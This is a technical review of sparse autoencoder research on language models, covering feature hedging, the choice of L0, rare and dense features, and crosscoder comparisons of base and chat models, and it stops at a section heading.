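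One study measured hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers added 64 features to the SAEs and continued training them. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same data without the added features. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should move along the new one's. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. Hedging was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

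A single feature added to an SAE with 8,192 features came to represent CSS files in web pages. Of the original features, the one that lost the largest component of the new feature's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link such files. Hedging should affect pairs like this.

The comparison across widths is uneven because adding 64 features enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Random directions may also be too easy a baseline to beat, since features tend to move in the directions where activations vary most, and new features probably lie there too. The mechanism is well supported, but the measure may exaggerate how much hedging remains in wide SAEs.

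### What happens when L0 is wrong?

The earlier experiment with 50 known directions, where the correct L0 was 11, comes from a broader study of L0 by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They also ran a smaller test with five concepts, an average of two present per input. They started a BatchTopK SAE from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, below that average, and training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary. When one concept tended to occur with the other four, the features for those four each took on some of its direction. When it tended to be absent if they were present, they took on a negative amount of its direction. The features did not mix when the concepts were uncorrelated.

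L0 can also be too high. In the test with 50 directions, an SAE with L0 at 18 learned mixtures, though many of its features remained correct. With L0 at 5, every feature was wrong to some extent. So researchers who follow the usual preference for sparser explanations can end up choosing the SAE with more incorrect features.

They also prove, for a simplified TopK SAE, that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than k concepts. With a fixed k, such inputs would be hard to avoid, since the number of concepts surely varies from one piece of text to another. But the proof implies mixing between any two concepts that sometimes occur together, while the experiment showed none between uncorrelated ones. This may be because the proof leaves out the offsets, which can supply the average contribution of the missing concepts.

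Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error at the same L0. These results undermine that method, because when L0 is too low, a dictionary that mixes features has lower error than a correct one.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took SAEs trained on language models, discarded their encoders, kept the directions, and calculated new sparse activations for each input. Directions learned at a high L0 were better than those learned at a low L0, even when the new activations were equally sparse. This suggests that a low L0 during training harms the directions themselves.

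### Each rule assumes a shape

All of these examples assume that a concept is a direction. Hindupur and colleagues argue that different sparsity rules suit different concepts, and their argument depends on where a feature can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie along the same line at distances of 1, 2 and 3, one boundary can isolate the nearest and another the farthest, but no single boundary can isolate the middle one. A TopK feature fires when its score is among the k highest, so the region where it fires depends on the other features and consists of pyramid-shaped pieces.

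One experiment tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. Straight lines could separate the outer clusters but not the inner ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one at any sparsity tested. TopK features did somewhat poorly on both. A new design called SpaDE, which measures distances from learned points instead of scores along directions, reached 1 on both.

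TopK's fixed k also limits which features it can represent well. In another test, the clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its number of dimensions. An SAE with k set to 32 would therefore represent the three lowest-dimensional concepts well and the other two badly. The same problem appeared in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech needed different values of k.

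The clusters favor SpaDE, however, because each input belongs to exactly one cluster, which suits a method based on distance. A language model's activation usually combines many concepts. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts, and they do not present SpaDE as the best design for every case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a dictionary of directions can produce reconstructions of any length, while a dictionary of points can only produce weighted averages of its points. Either design could hide concepts that fit the other. The experiments show that this can happen, but they don't measure how many of a language model's concepts a given rule misses.

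### What do Matryoshka SAEs change?

A Matryoshka SAE is an attempt to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose increasing sizes m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub> and so on up to the full width, and add up the reconstruction errors for all of them:

$$L = \sum_{j} \Big\| x - c - \sum_{i\le m_j} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

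The first m<sub>1</sub> features alone have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can, then the first m<sub>2</sub>, and so on. L<sub>aux</sub> is the auxiliary loss for dead features.

Suppose "animal" is the only feature in the first group. If it does not fire on dogs, the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore raises the first group's error by 1, a penalty that it did not have in the ordinary SAE.

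On Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced the absorption rate to 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 features in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. They needed one feature per first letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. However, they explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of wide SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental.

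But the small inner groups act as narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. With the frequencies used above, the best single feature for the first group is "animal" with some "dog" mixed in. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance absorption against hedging by giving the inner groups less weight. In an artificial example, absorption subtracted the child concept from the parent's encoder and hedging added it, and at the right weight the two effects nearly cancelled. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each step inward gave better results than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests, but not all. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso do not expect one weight to suit every concept.

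Researchers also choose the group sizes before training. A Matryoshka SAE will put its most widely useful features in the first group whether that group holds 128 features or 2,048, so this choice sets the boundary between general and specific features.

### Is there a right setting, and can anyone find it?

The artificial experiments give some support to the view that these failures come from bad settings and that good settings would reveal the network's real features. At the correct L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE recovered all 50 directions, and JumpReLU SAEs tended to settle near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapted also shows that, under strict conditions, there is only one dictionary to find.

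Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a way to estimate the correct L0 for a language model. If many features have taken on part of the same concept, their directions should be more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features in one dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|d_i\cdot d_j|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

If two perpendicular features each take on a component of 0.3 from a third concept, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. In a test with 50 directions, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0.

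They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply. An L0 of about 200 also gave the best results on a set of more than 100 classification tasks that each used only a few features. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, many published features are mixtures of correlated concepts.

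The agreement between two different measures is the best evidence that some ranges of L0 are better than others. It does not show that the features at an L0 of 200 are correct, because a dictionary of random directions would also have a very low average similarity. Concepts that the network really represents by similar directions would raise the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, since some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. A version that adjusts L0 during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

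Other criteria point to different values:

- For first-letter features, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against treating these as optimal, because the results varied by letter.
- On layer 12 of the same model, the average similarity was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK but at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.
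- Agreement between seeds favors a small k, as the earlier comparisons showed, although they used smaller networks, which may need fewer active features.

Using reproducibility to choose L0 is a problem. When L0 is too low, the same kind of mixing lowers the loss in every run, so different seeds could agree on the same wrong features.

Some methods set L0 automatically. Approximate feature activation (AFA) assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular and adds features until their combined length is close to that of the input. In the experiments of *ClasSAE* (2026), an SAE of this type settled at about 1,184 active features, while the other designs had targets of about 380. It explained 99% of the variance, but so many active features are hard to interpret, and a good reconstruction does not show that the number is right. Another approach is to pick the SAE that gives the shortest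 total description of the activations. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this can't be used to set L0 at a fixed width, because it requires all the candidate SAEs to reconstruct about equally well.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty and gives it the weight that produces the highest monosemanticity score without making reconstruction worse. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one kind of thing. This method requires no labels, but because the weight was chosen to maximize the score, the score is no longer independent evidence that the network's concepts are so tidy.

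The penalty weight needed for a given L0 differs between models, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) adjusts the weight during training until the SAE reaches the target L0. Researchers can then compare sparsity rules at the same L0. Choosing the target is harder than reaching it, and the best L0 may differ between rules.

Width is harder to choose than L0. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, the reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 features, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop adding features. The two settings also depend on each other. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 features for their 50 directions, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and even at that L0, hedging left the features impure. Searching for the best L0 at one width may therefore find only the least distorted dictionary of that size.

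## Are very rare and very frequent features facts about the network?

The sparsity rule sets how many features fire on an average input, but not how often each one fires. Researchers measure each feature's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and plot a histogram of the densities on a logarithmic scale. The features at the two ends have been the hardest to explain. Some SAEs contain thousands of features that fire about once in ten million tokens, and many contain a few that fire on a tenth or even half of all tokens. Researchers have changed their minds about whether either group comes from the network.

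### The ultra-rare cluster

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, and many of the feature density histograms had two peaks. In one SAE, the peaks were near densities of 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. They informally estimated that almost all the features in the denser group were interpretable and almost none in the rarer group were. In very wide SAEs, most features were in the rarer group.

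These features were useless in practice, but they didn't count as dead. Resampling applied only to features that hadn't fired for 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens. A feature with a density of 10<sup>−7</sup> would fire about ten times in that span, so it would almost never be resampled. Bricken and colleagues noticed that longer training killed more of the rare features, and they thought the cluster was probably an artefact of training.

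Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replicated the work on another small network and reached a different view in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. More than half of the features in Nanda's SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had encoder weights that pointed the same way, and 95% of them fired together on one input, but their decoder directions had little in common. An SAE trained with another seed had a cluster of rare features with almost the same encoder direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model".

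He could not work out what the direction meant. He trained another SAE whose weights had to stay at right angles to it, but a cluster of rare features still formed, sharing a new direction.

A similarity of 0.96 between two runs can't be a coincidence when the network has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so something common to both runs must have produced it. That could be the network or the training recipe, since the runs differed only in their seed.

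### How training can produce the same direction twice

When Anthropic blamed the L1 penalty for the rare features in February 2024, it also proposed an explanation for their shared direction, which depends on a detail of the encoder. Bricken and colleagues' SAEs subtracted the decoder's offset c from the activations before encoding them. If W is the set of neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset, a feature's score splits into three parts:

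$$w_i\cdot(x-c)+b_i=\sum_{j\in W}w_{ij}(x_j-c_j)+\sum_{j\notin W}w_{ij}(x_j-c_j)+b_i$$

For the neurons in W, x<sub>j</sub> hardly varies, so x<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub> is nearly the same on every input. The first sum is therefore almost constant and works as a second offset. A rare cluster could then form as follows:

1. A feature starts with a random direction that doesn't help the reconstruction. Whenever it fires, training pushes its activation down.
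2. Each such update lowers the offset b<sub>i</sub> and also changes every encoder weight by an amount proportional to −(x<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub>).
3. The feature fires mostly when neurons with large positive weights are strongly active, so the updates shrink those weights towards zero.
4. On the weakly active neurons, x<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub> has the same sign and size every time, so the changes add up.
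5. The feature fires less and less often. Because it gets these updates only when it fires, its decline slows down, and it may still be firing occasionally when training ends.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is always about 0 and its entry in c is 0.5. The encoder then receives about −0.5 from this neuron on every input. A weight of 2 subtracts about 1 from the feature's score, as lowering b<sub>i</sub> by 1 would.

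All the dying features receive the same constants, so their encoder weights come to point the same way. A new seed changes the starting weights but not which neurons are weakly active, so the encoder weights reach the same direction again. Nothing aligns the decoder directions, which Nanda found indistinguishable from random ones.

Anthropic found that the rare features did have almost all their encoder weight on the weakly active neurons, while ordinary features had similar weights on those neurons but large weights on others too. The explanation of how the weights got there is still a hypothesis. A direct test would be to train the same SAE without subtracting c and see whether the shared direction disappears, but Anthropic's note does not report one. Nanda's second experiment seems compatible with the hypothesis, because several different mixtures of weakly active neurons could lower a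 score, and blocking one mixture would leave the others.

The size of the cluster also seems to depend on how the SAE is trained. The cluster held about 60% of the features in Nanda's SAE and about 7% in the one Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. Nanda suspected that his simpler way of resetting features caused the difference, although the two networks were also different.

If Anthropic is right, Nanda's direction reflects one fact about the network, which is which neurons are weakly active, but the thousands of features that share it do not represent thousands of rare concepts. A pattern's recurrence across seeds rules out the starting weights as its cause, but not the L1 penalty or the subtracted offset, which were the same in every run. The matching method also matters, because these features would look extremely stable if compared by encoder weights and not stable at all if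 compared by decoder directions.

### Changing verdicts on dense features

The features at the other end of the histogram, which fire on a large share of tokens, are usually called dense. They became a problem when researchers looked for penalties that, unlike L1, don't shrink large activations. In the same February 2024 update, Anthropic described SAEs trained with this penalty on each activation f:

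$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

A tanh penalty levels off as activation grows. If B is 4, the penalty on an activation of 5 is 5A under L1 with weight A but only 0.25A under tanh, so the tanh penalty does little to shrink activations that are already strong.

The tanh SAEs achieved a better trade-off between L0 and how well the network performed with reconstructed activations, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a larger number of frequent features, some of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. They varied A and B widely, tried small changes to the architecture, and then put the method aside. Even a heavy penalty did not remove the frequent features, which suggests that they did not appear only because tanh penalized strong activations lightly.

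In June 2024 Anthropic compared L1 SAEs with two newer designs, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE calculates separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

| SAE | L0 | Features firing on over 1% of tokens | Features firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

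The researchers concluded that both newer designs produce more dense features. For the Gated SAE, this depends on the cutoff. It had about 14 times as many features as the L1 SAE above 0.1%, but fewer above 1%. The researchers also scored 100 features for clarity without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no noticeable difference between the designs.

In SAEs with many active features (k = 100), dozens of dense features fired on more than 10% of tokens and still seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic advised using a lower L0, where dense features "don't seem to be pathological". The researchers added that the tanh penalty may have been less harmful than they had thought. By January 2025, Anthropic's recipe used tanh again, and the recipe's description does not mention dense features.

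So researchers became less concerned about dense features over a year in which nobody had established what those features were. During that year, wider dictionaries and better sparsity rules allowed them to work at a lower L0, where the features caused less trouble.

Some direct evidence came in April 2025, when Anthropic examined the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of a network's feedforward layers from their inputs, instead of reconstructing activations. The researchers had often assumed that such dense features were noise, but they found a plausible meaning for six of the ten, including features for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end. They were surprised to find dense features in such a large dictionary, because feature splitting might have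 broken them into narrower ones. They suspected that the other four also had a meaningful role.

### A penalty on frequent features

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to remove dense features from JumpReLU SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that the usual L0 penalty is proportional to the average firing frequency, so it is indifferent to the spread around that average. If p<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of tokens on which feature i fires, the usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the p<sub>i</sub>. They replaced it with

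$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

The constant p<sub>0</sub> sets the frequency at which the second term overtakes the first. If p<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, the usual penalty is 0.5λ both for one feature that fires on 50% of tokens and for fifty features that each fire on 1%. The new penalty is 3λ for the single feature and 0.55λ for the fifty together. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by replacing a dense feature with many sparse ones, provided the reconstruction error doesn't increase too much.

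They tested this with SAEs of about 131,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed the most frequent features and left the rest of the histogram almost unchanged, but reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0. To judge the effect on interpretability, they weighted each feature's score by how often it fires, because a handful of constantly active, unreadable features would barely affect an ordinary average over 131,000. The weighted scores tended to be better than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs, while the unweighted scores showed no clear pattern.

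Smith and colleagues doubted whether this was progress. They worried that the dense features might represent something nobody had managed to interpret, and that the penalty might just be splitting them into equally obscure pieces. The weighted scores give some evidence against the second worry, because equally obscure pieces would leave the weighted average unchanged. But even if the pieces are easier to interpret, they may not be closer to what the network represents.

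A reader pressed this point in a published exchange about *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. The reader suggested that dense features might be the axes of a region in which the activations vary on nearly every token, or parts of a frequent concept that takes up several dimensions. Each feature would then fire often and look meaningless by itself, and splitting these features would make the SAE less faithful to the network even as its interpretability scores rose. The reader also found the penalty arbitrary, because the average number of active features relates to how briefly one can describe the activations, but no similar argument explains why the spread of firing frequencies should matter.

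The researchers agreed that something like this could well be happening and said they were offering a proof of concept. One of them argued that an arbitrary training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader replied that automated interpretability scores don't reliably measure this. The real disagreement seems to be about whether they do, and the experiments do not resolve it because they used those scores as their main evidence.

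Gemma Scope 2 was trained with a penalty on frequent features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the penalty applied to every SAE in the release, along with the related tools. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version eliminated every feature with a frequency above 10%. Finding no frequent features in this collection therefore reflects the penalty and is not evidence about Gemma 3.

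### Remove the subspace and retrain

A more informative experiment changes the activations and leaves the recipe alone. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and took the subspace that its dense features span, meaning every direction that one can build by combining theirs. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover this subspace, the activations without it are

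$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

They then trained a new SAE on x′. As a control, they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features and trained a third SAE. They did all of this at two widths, 16,384 and 32,768.

Almost no dense features returned in the new SAE. They should have if the recipe produced them from whatever activations it received. The control SAE still had many, so deleting some directions and retraining does not generally remove dense features. The recipe was the same each time, so the difference must come from something in the activations.

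Nanda tried a similar experiment on the ultra-rare features and got the opposite result. When he blocked the direction they shared, the rare cluster formed again around another one, as one would expect if training creates such a cluster in whatever direction is available. The two experiments aren't exactly parallel, because Nanda restricted the SAE's weights and Sun and colleagues edited the activations. Still, the contrast is probably the best evidence that the two ends of the histogram have different causes.

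Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so these features are probably not left over from unfinished training. The sparsity rule could still contribute to them, because it acts from the start of training.

Dense features fire so often that their subspace probably accounts for much more of the variance than the control, which was the subspace of an equal number of sparse features. A control that removed equally variable directions would show whether the dense features depend on this particular subspace or on any directions with a lot of variance. Layer 25 is also the model's last layer, and dense features are unusually common in the last two layers, so the result may not apply equally to the middle ones.

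Even a perfect control would not show whether the network itself represents anything dense. Suppose ten unrelated concepts each occur on 3% of tokens and all have a component along one direction. An SAE feature for that direction could fire whenever any of the ten is present, on about 26% of tokens. Removing the direction would permanently remove the dense feature, even though every concept involved is rare. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures like this, but they cannot yet tell which ones.

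### One subspace, many possible features

The test is about a subspace, and an SAE can cover the same subspace with different sets of features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper on the same question, reports that the dense subspace was robust to a change of seed but the individual dense features were not. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in their unstable features. The sparsity rule does little to favor one set of axes here, because when several directions are active on most tokens, rotating the axes within their subspace hardly changes the number of active features.

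The tool also affects how many dense features there are. Most of the densest ones come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this by scoring each feature on its best partner:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The score is close to 1 when two features have nearly opposite encoder weights and nearly opposite decoder directions. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked for such pairs and found none. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. High scores coincided with high density in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

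A likely reason is that SAE activations can't be negative, so a quantity that the network stores as positive or negative along a single line needs two features, one for each sign. A researcher would then count two dense features for one quantity. Anthropic did not find such pairs among the dense features of its cross-layer transcoder, and noted that there was no reason to expect them in a tool that solves a different problem.

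The network also seems to use some of these directions. One pair of dense features in layer 25 closely tracks how uncertain Gemma 2 2B is about the next token. Removing the pair's direction from the network's activations changed that uncertainty far more than removing randomly chosen features did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the network's rescaling of its activations, which suggests that the network adjusts its confidence through this rescaling.

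Other dense features track the position of a token in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. At layer 25, about 20% of dense features raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. Position and the next letter always matter for prediction, so it makes sense for a network to represent them on nearly every token.

A stranger group of features in the middle layers seems to change meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair of opposite features separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the network along such directions and asked a language model which side of the pair the generated text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the language model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when given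 examples from other passages. Standard descriptions pool examples from many texts, so they would make these features look like noise. The researchers admit that the features might instead represent something general that is hard to put into words.

Explanations based on variance alone have held up less well. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, reports that dense features align with the directions in which activations vary most. In the longer study by Sun and colleagues, this was true mainly of one pair of features, which covered most of the most variable direction. When they varied L0 and dictionary size in the middle layer, features aligned with that direction appeared at every setting and never became much more common. This test is useful because it varies the training settings as well as the activations, but it covers only this one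 kind of dense feature.

Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense features they found. They also attribute some apparent changes in the number of dense features between early layers to variation in SAE training, because the changes appear at cutoffs of 5% and 10% but not at 20% and 30%.

Their results strengthen the objection to Google DeepMind's penalty, since a penalty that removes all dense features would presumably also remove or split the ones that track uncertainty and position. One could test this by training SAEs with and without the penalty on the same layer, then measuring how well each reconstructs the dense subspace and how many features it uses. If the penalized SAE reconstructed the subspace equally well but used many more features, the penalty would have split the dense features. If the penalized SAE reconstructed it poorly, the penalty would have discarded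 part of what the network represents. Neither team reports this comparison.

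## When two models are compared, are the differences found real?

Researchers also use learned dictionaries to find what changed inside a language model during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor (the base model) into, for example, a chat assistant. They call this model diffing. It appeals to people who check models for safety, because fine-tuning can introduce problems such as flattery or deception, and a list of changes should be much shorter than a list of everything the model represents. But the list is useful only if the changes on it come from fine-tuning and not from training the dictionary.

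According to *SharedSAE* (2026), the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for both.

### One list of features with two directions each

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text. For each token, an encoder takes both models' activations and calculates one activation f<sub>i</sub> for each feature. Each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. The loss adds both reconstruction errors to an L1 penalty:

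$$L = \|x^{\text{base}}-\hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

If only the chat model represents a concept, the feature's base direction has nothing to reconstruct, and the penalty should shrink it to zero. The relative length (or norm) of the two directions therefore looks like a natural test of which model a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

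$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. A feature counts as chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most one fifth as long as its chat direction. Features that score up to 0.1 are base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

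Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Some of the exclusive features made sense, but most were not immediately interpretable.

The clear groups depend on the penalty adding the two lengths separately. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that measuring the length of both directions together, as one long list of numbers, does not produce exclusive features. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.15. Shortening the base direction by 0.01 lowers the combined length by only about 0.0015, and by less as the base direction shrinks. It always lowers the sum of the lengths by 0.01, so the pressure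 to shorten the base direction stays the same until it reaches zero.

### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

Minder and colleagues point out that a feature can have a base direction of length zero even when the base model represents the concept. They describe two ways the L1 penalty can cause this.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 whenever its concept occurs, and the concept has strength b in one of the models. The best length w for that model's direction minimizes

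$$(b-w)^2+\lambda w, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\max\left(0,\;b-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty takes the same amount off both directions, so it removes a larger share of the weaker one. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1.0 in the chat model gets a chat direction of length 0.8. The result for the base direction depends on the concept's strength there:

| Strength in base model | Learned length in base model | Score from true strengths | Score from learned lengths |
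|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The first concept gets the same score as a concept that is completely absent from the base model. It would have been a borderline chat-only case anyway, but the second would not. At this setting, a concept can be up to 36% as strong in the base model as in the chat model and still be labeled chat-only, compared with 20% without shrinkage.

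The second fault is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two features for one shared concept. Suppose both models represent a concept along a direction of length 1. One shared feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together also add 2 in total and give the same reconstruction. The loss is therefore the same for a correct description and for one that lists two differences between the models where none exists.

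Decoupling can also reduce the number of features the dictionary needs. If a concept sometimes occurs in both models and sometimes in only one of them, an accurate description needs a shared feature, a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with just the two exclusive features if both also cover the shared cases. BatchTopK limits the number of active features, so it favors the accurate description, which needs one active feature in the shared cases instead of two. It also doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, which should reduce shrinkage.

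### Measuring whether the concept is really absent

To detect these faults, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\left\|\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}-y^{m}(x)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here m is the model and y<sup>m</sup> is the target. If the target is the activation itself, a ratio near 0 means that the concept is mostly absent from the base model whenever the feature fires, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Two other targets separate the faults:

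- The error ratio uses the part of each activation that the crosscoder's other features leave unexplained. A high value suggests shrinkage, because the concept is present in the base model and nothing reconstructs it.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. A high value suggests decoupling, because other features are reconstructing the concept in the base model.

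Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The concept in the second row of the table above would have a reconstruction ratio of 0.10/0.80, or about 0.13, but would fail because its error ratio would be 0.30. Ignoring shrinkage, the decoupled concept would have an error ratio of 0 but would fail because its reconstruction ratio would be 1. The concept with a base strength of 0.15 would pass. A feature can therefore pass even if it is weakly present in the base model, and different cutoffs would give a different count of chat-specific features.

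### How many chat-only features survive?

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134.

Of the 3,176, only 982 had both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% can meet the stricter criteria for a chat-specific feature. Only 13 had both ratios below 0.2. Most of the 134 BatchTopK features met the criteria. BatchTopK also found more chat-specific features in total when the researchers included those with the next highest scores after the 134. It had 2,035 features with both ratios below 0.6 and 301 with both below 0.2. These counts may not be perfectly comparable, since at a looser threshold the paper reports more BatchTopK features than the 3,176 it says it compared.

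The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. They counted a label as false if latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
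| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

In every case, at least 50% of the L1 labels were false, rounded to the nearest percent. The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK than they may appear, because it labeled nothing there and so could not make a false label. Fine-tuning on medicine presumably changed something, but by this score the BatchTopK crosscoder found no change.

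The two crosscoders differed in more than their sparsity rule. The directions started at length 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK, a choice the researchers describe as crucial for training to converge, and only BatchTopK had an auxiliary loss for dead features. The experiment therefore compares two training setups rather than the sparsity rules alone. But these particular faults are the ones expected from the L1 loss, and the researchers found direct signs of decoupling. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), while the BatchTopK crosscoder had none. In about 60% of the L1 pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

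Kissane and colleagues had independently trained an L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same models, and it showed the same faults. Of its 16,384 features, 265 were chat-only. Its error ratios were even higher, which points to more shrinkage, and 17.7% of its chat-only features had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers 95% of shared features. Two teams using this recipe could each have found a clear group of chat-only features and taken the agreement as confirmation, even though the recipe would have produced the same artefact both times.

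### Do the chat-only features explain the chat model's behavior?

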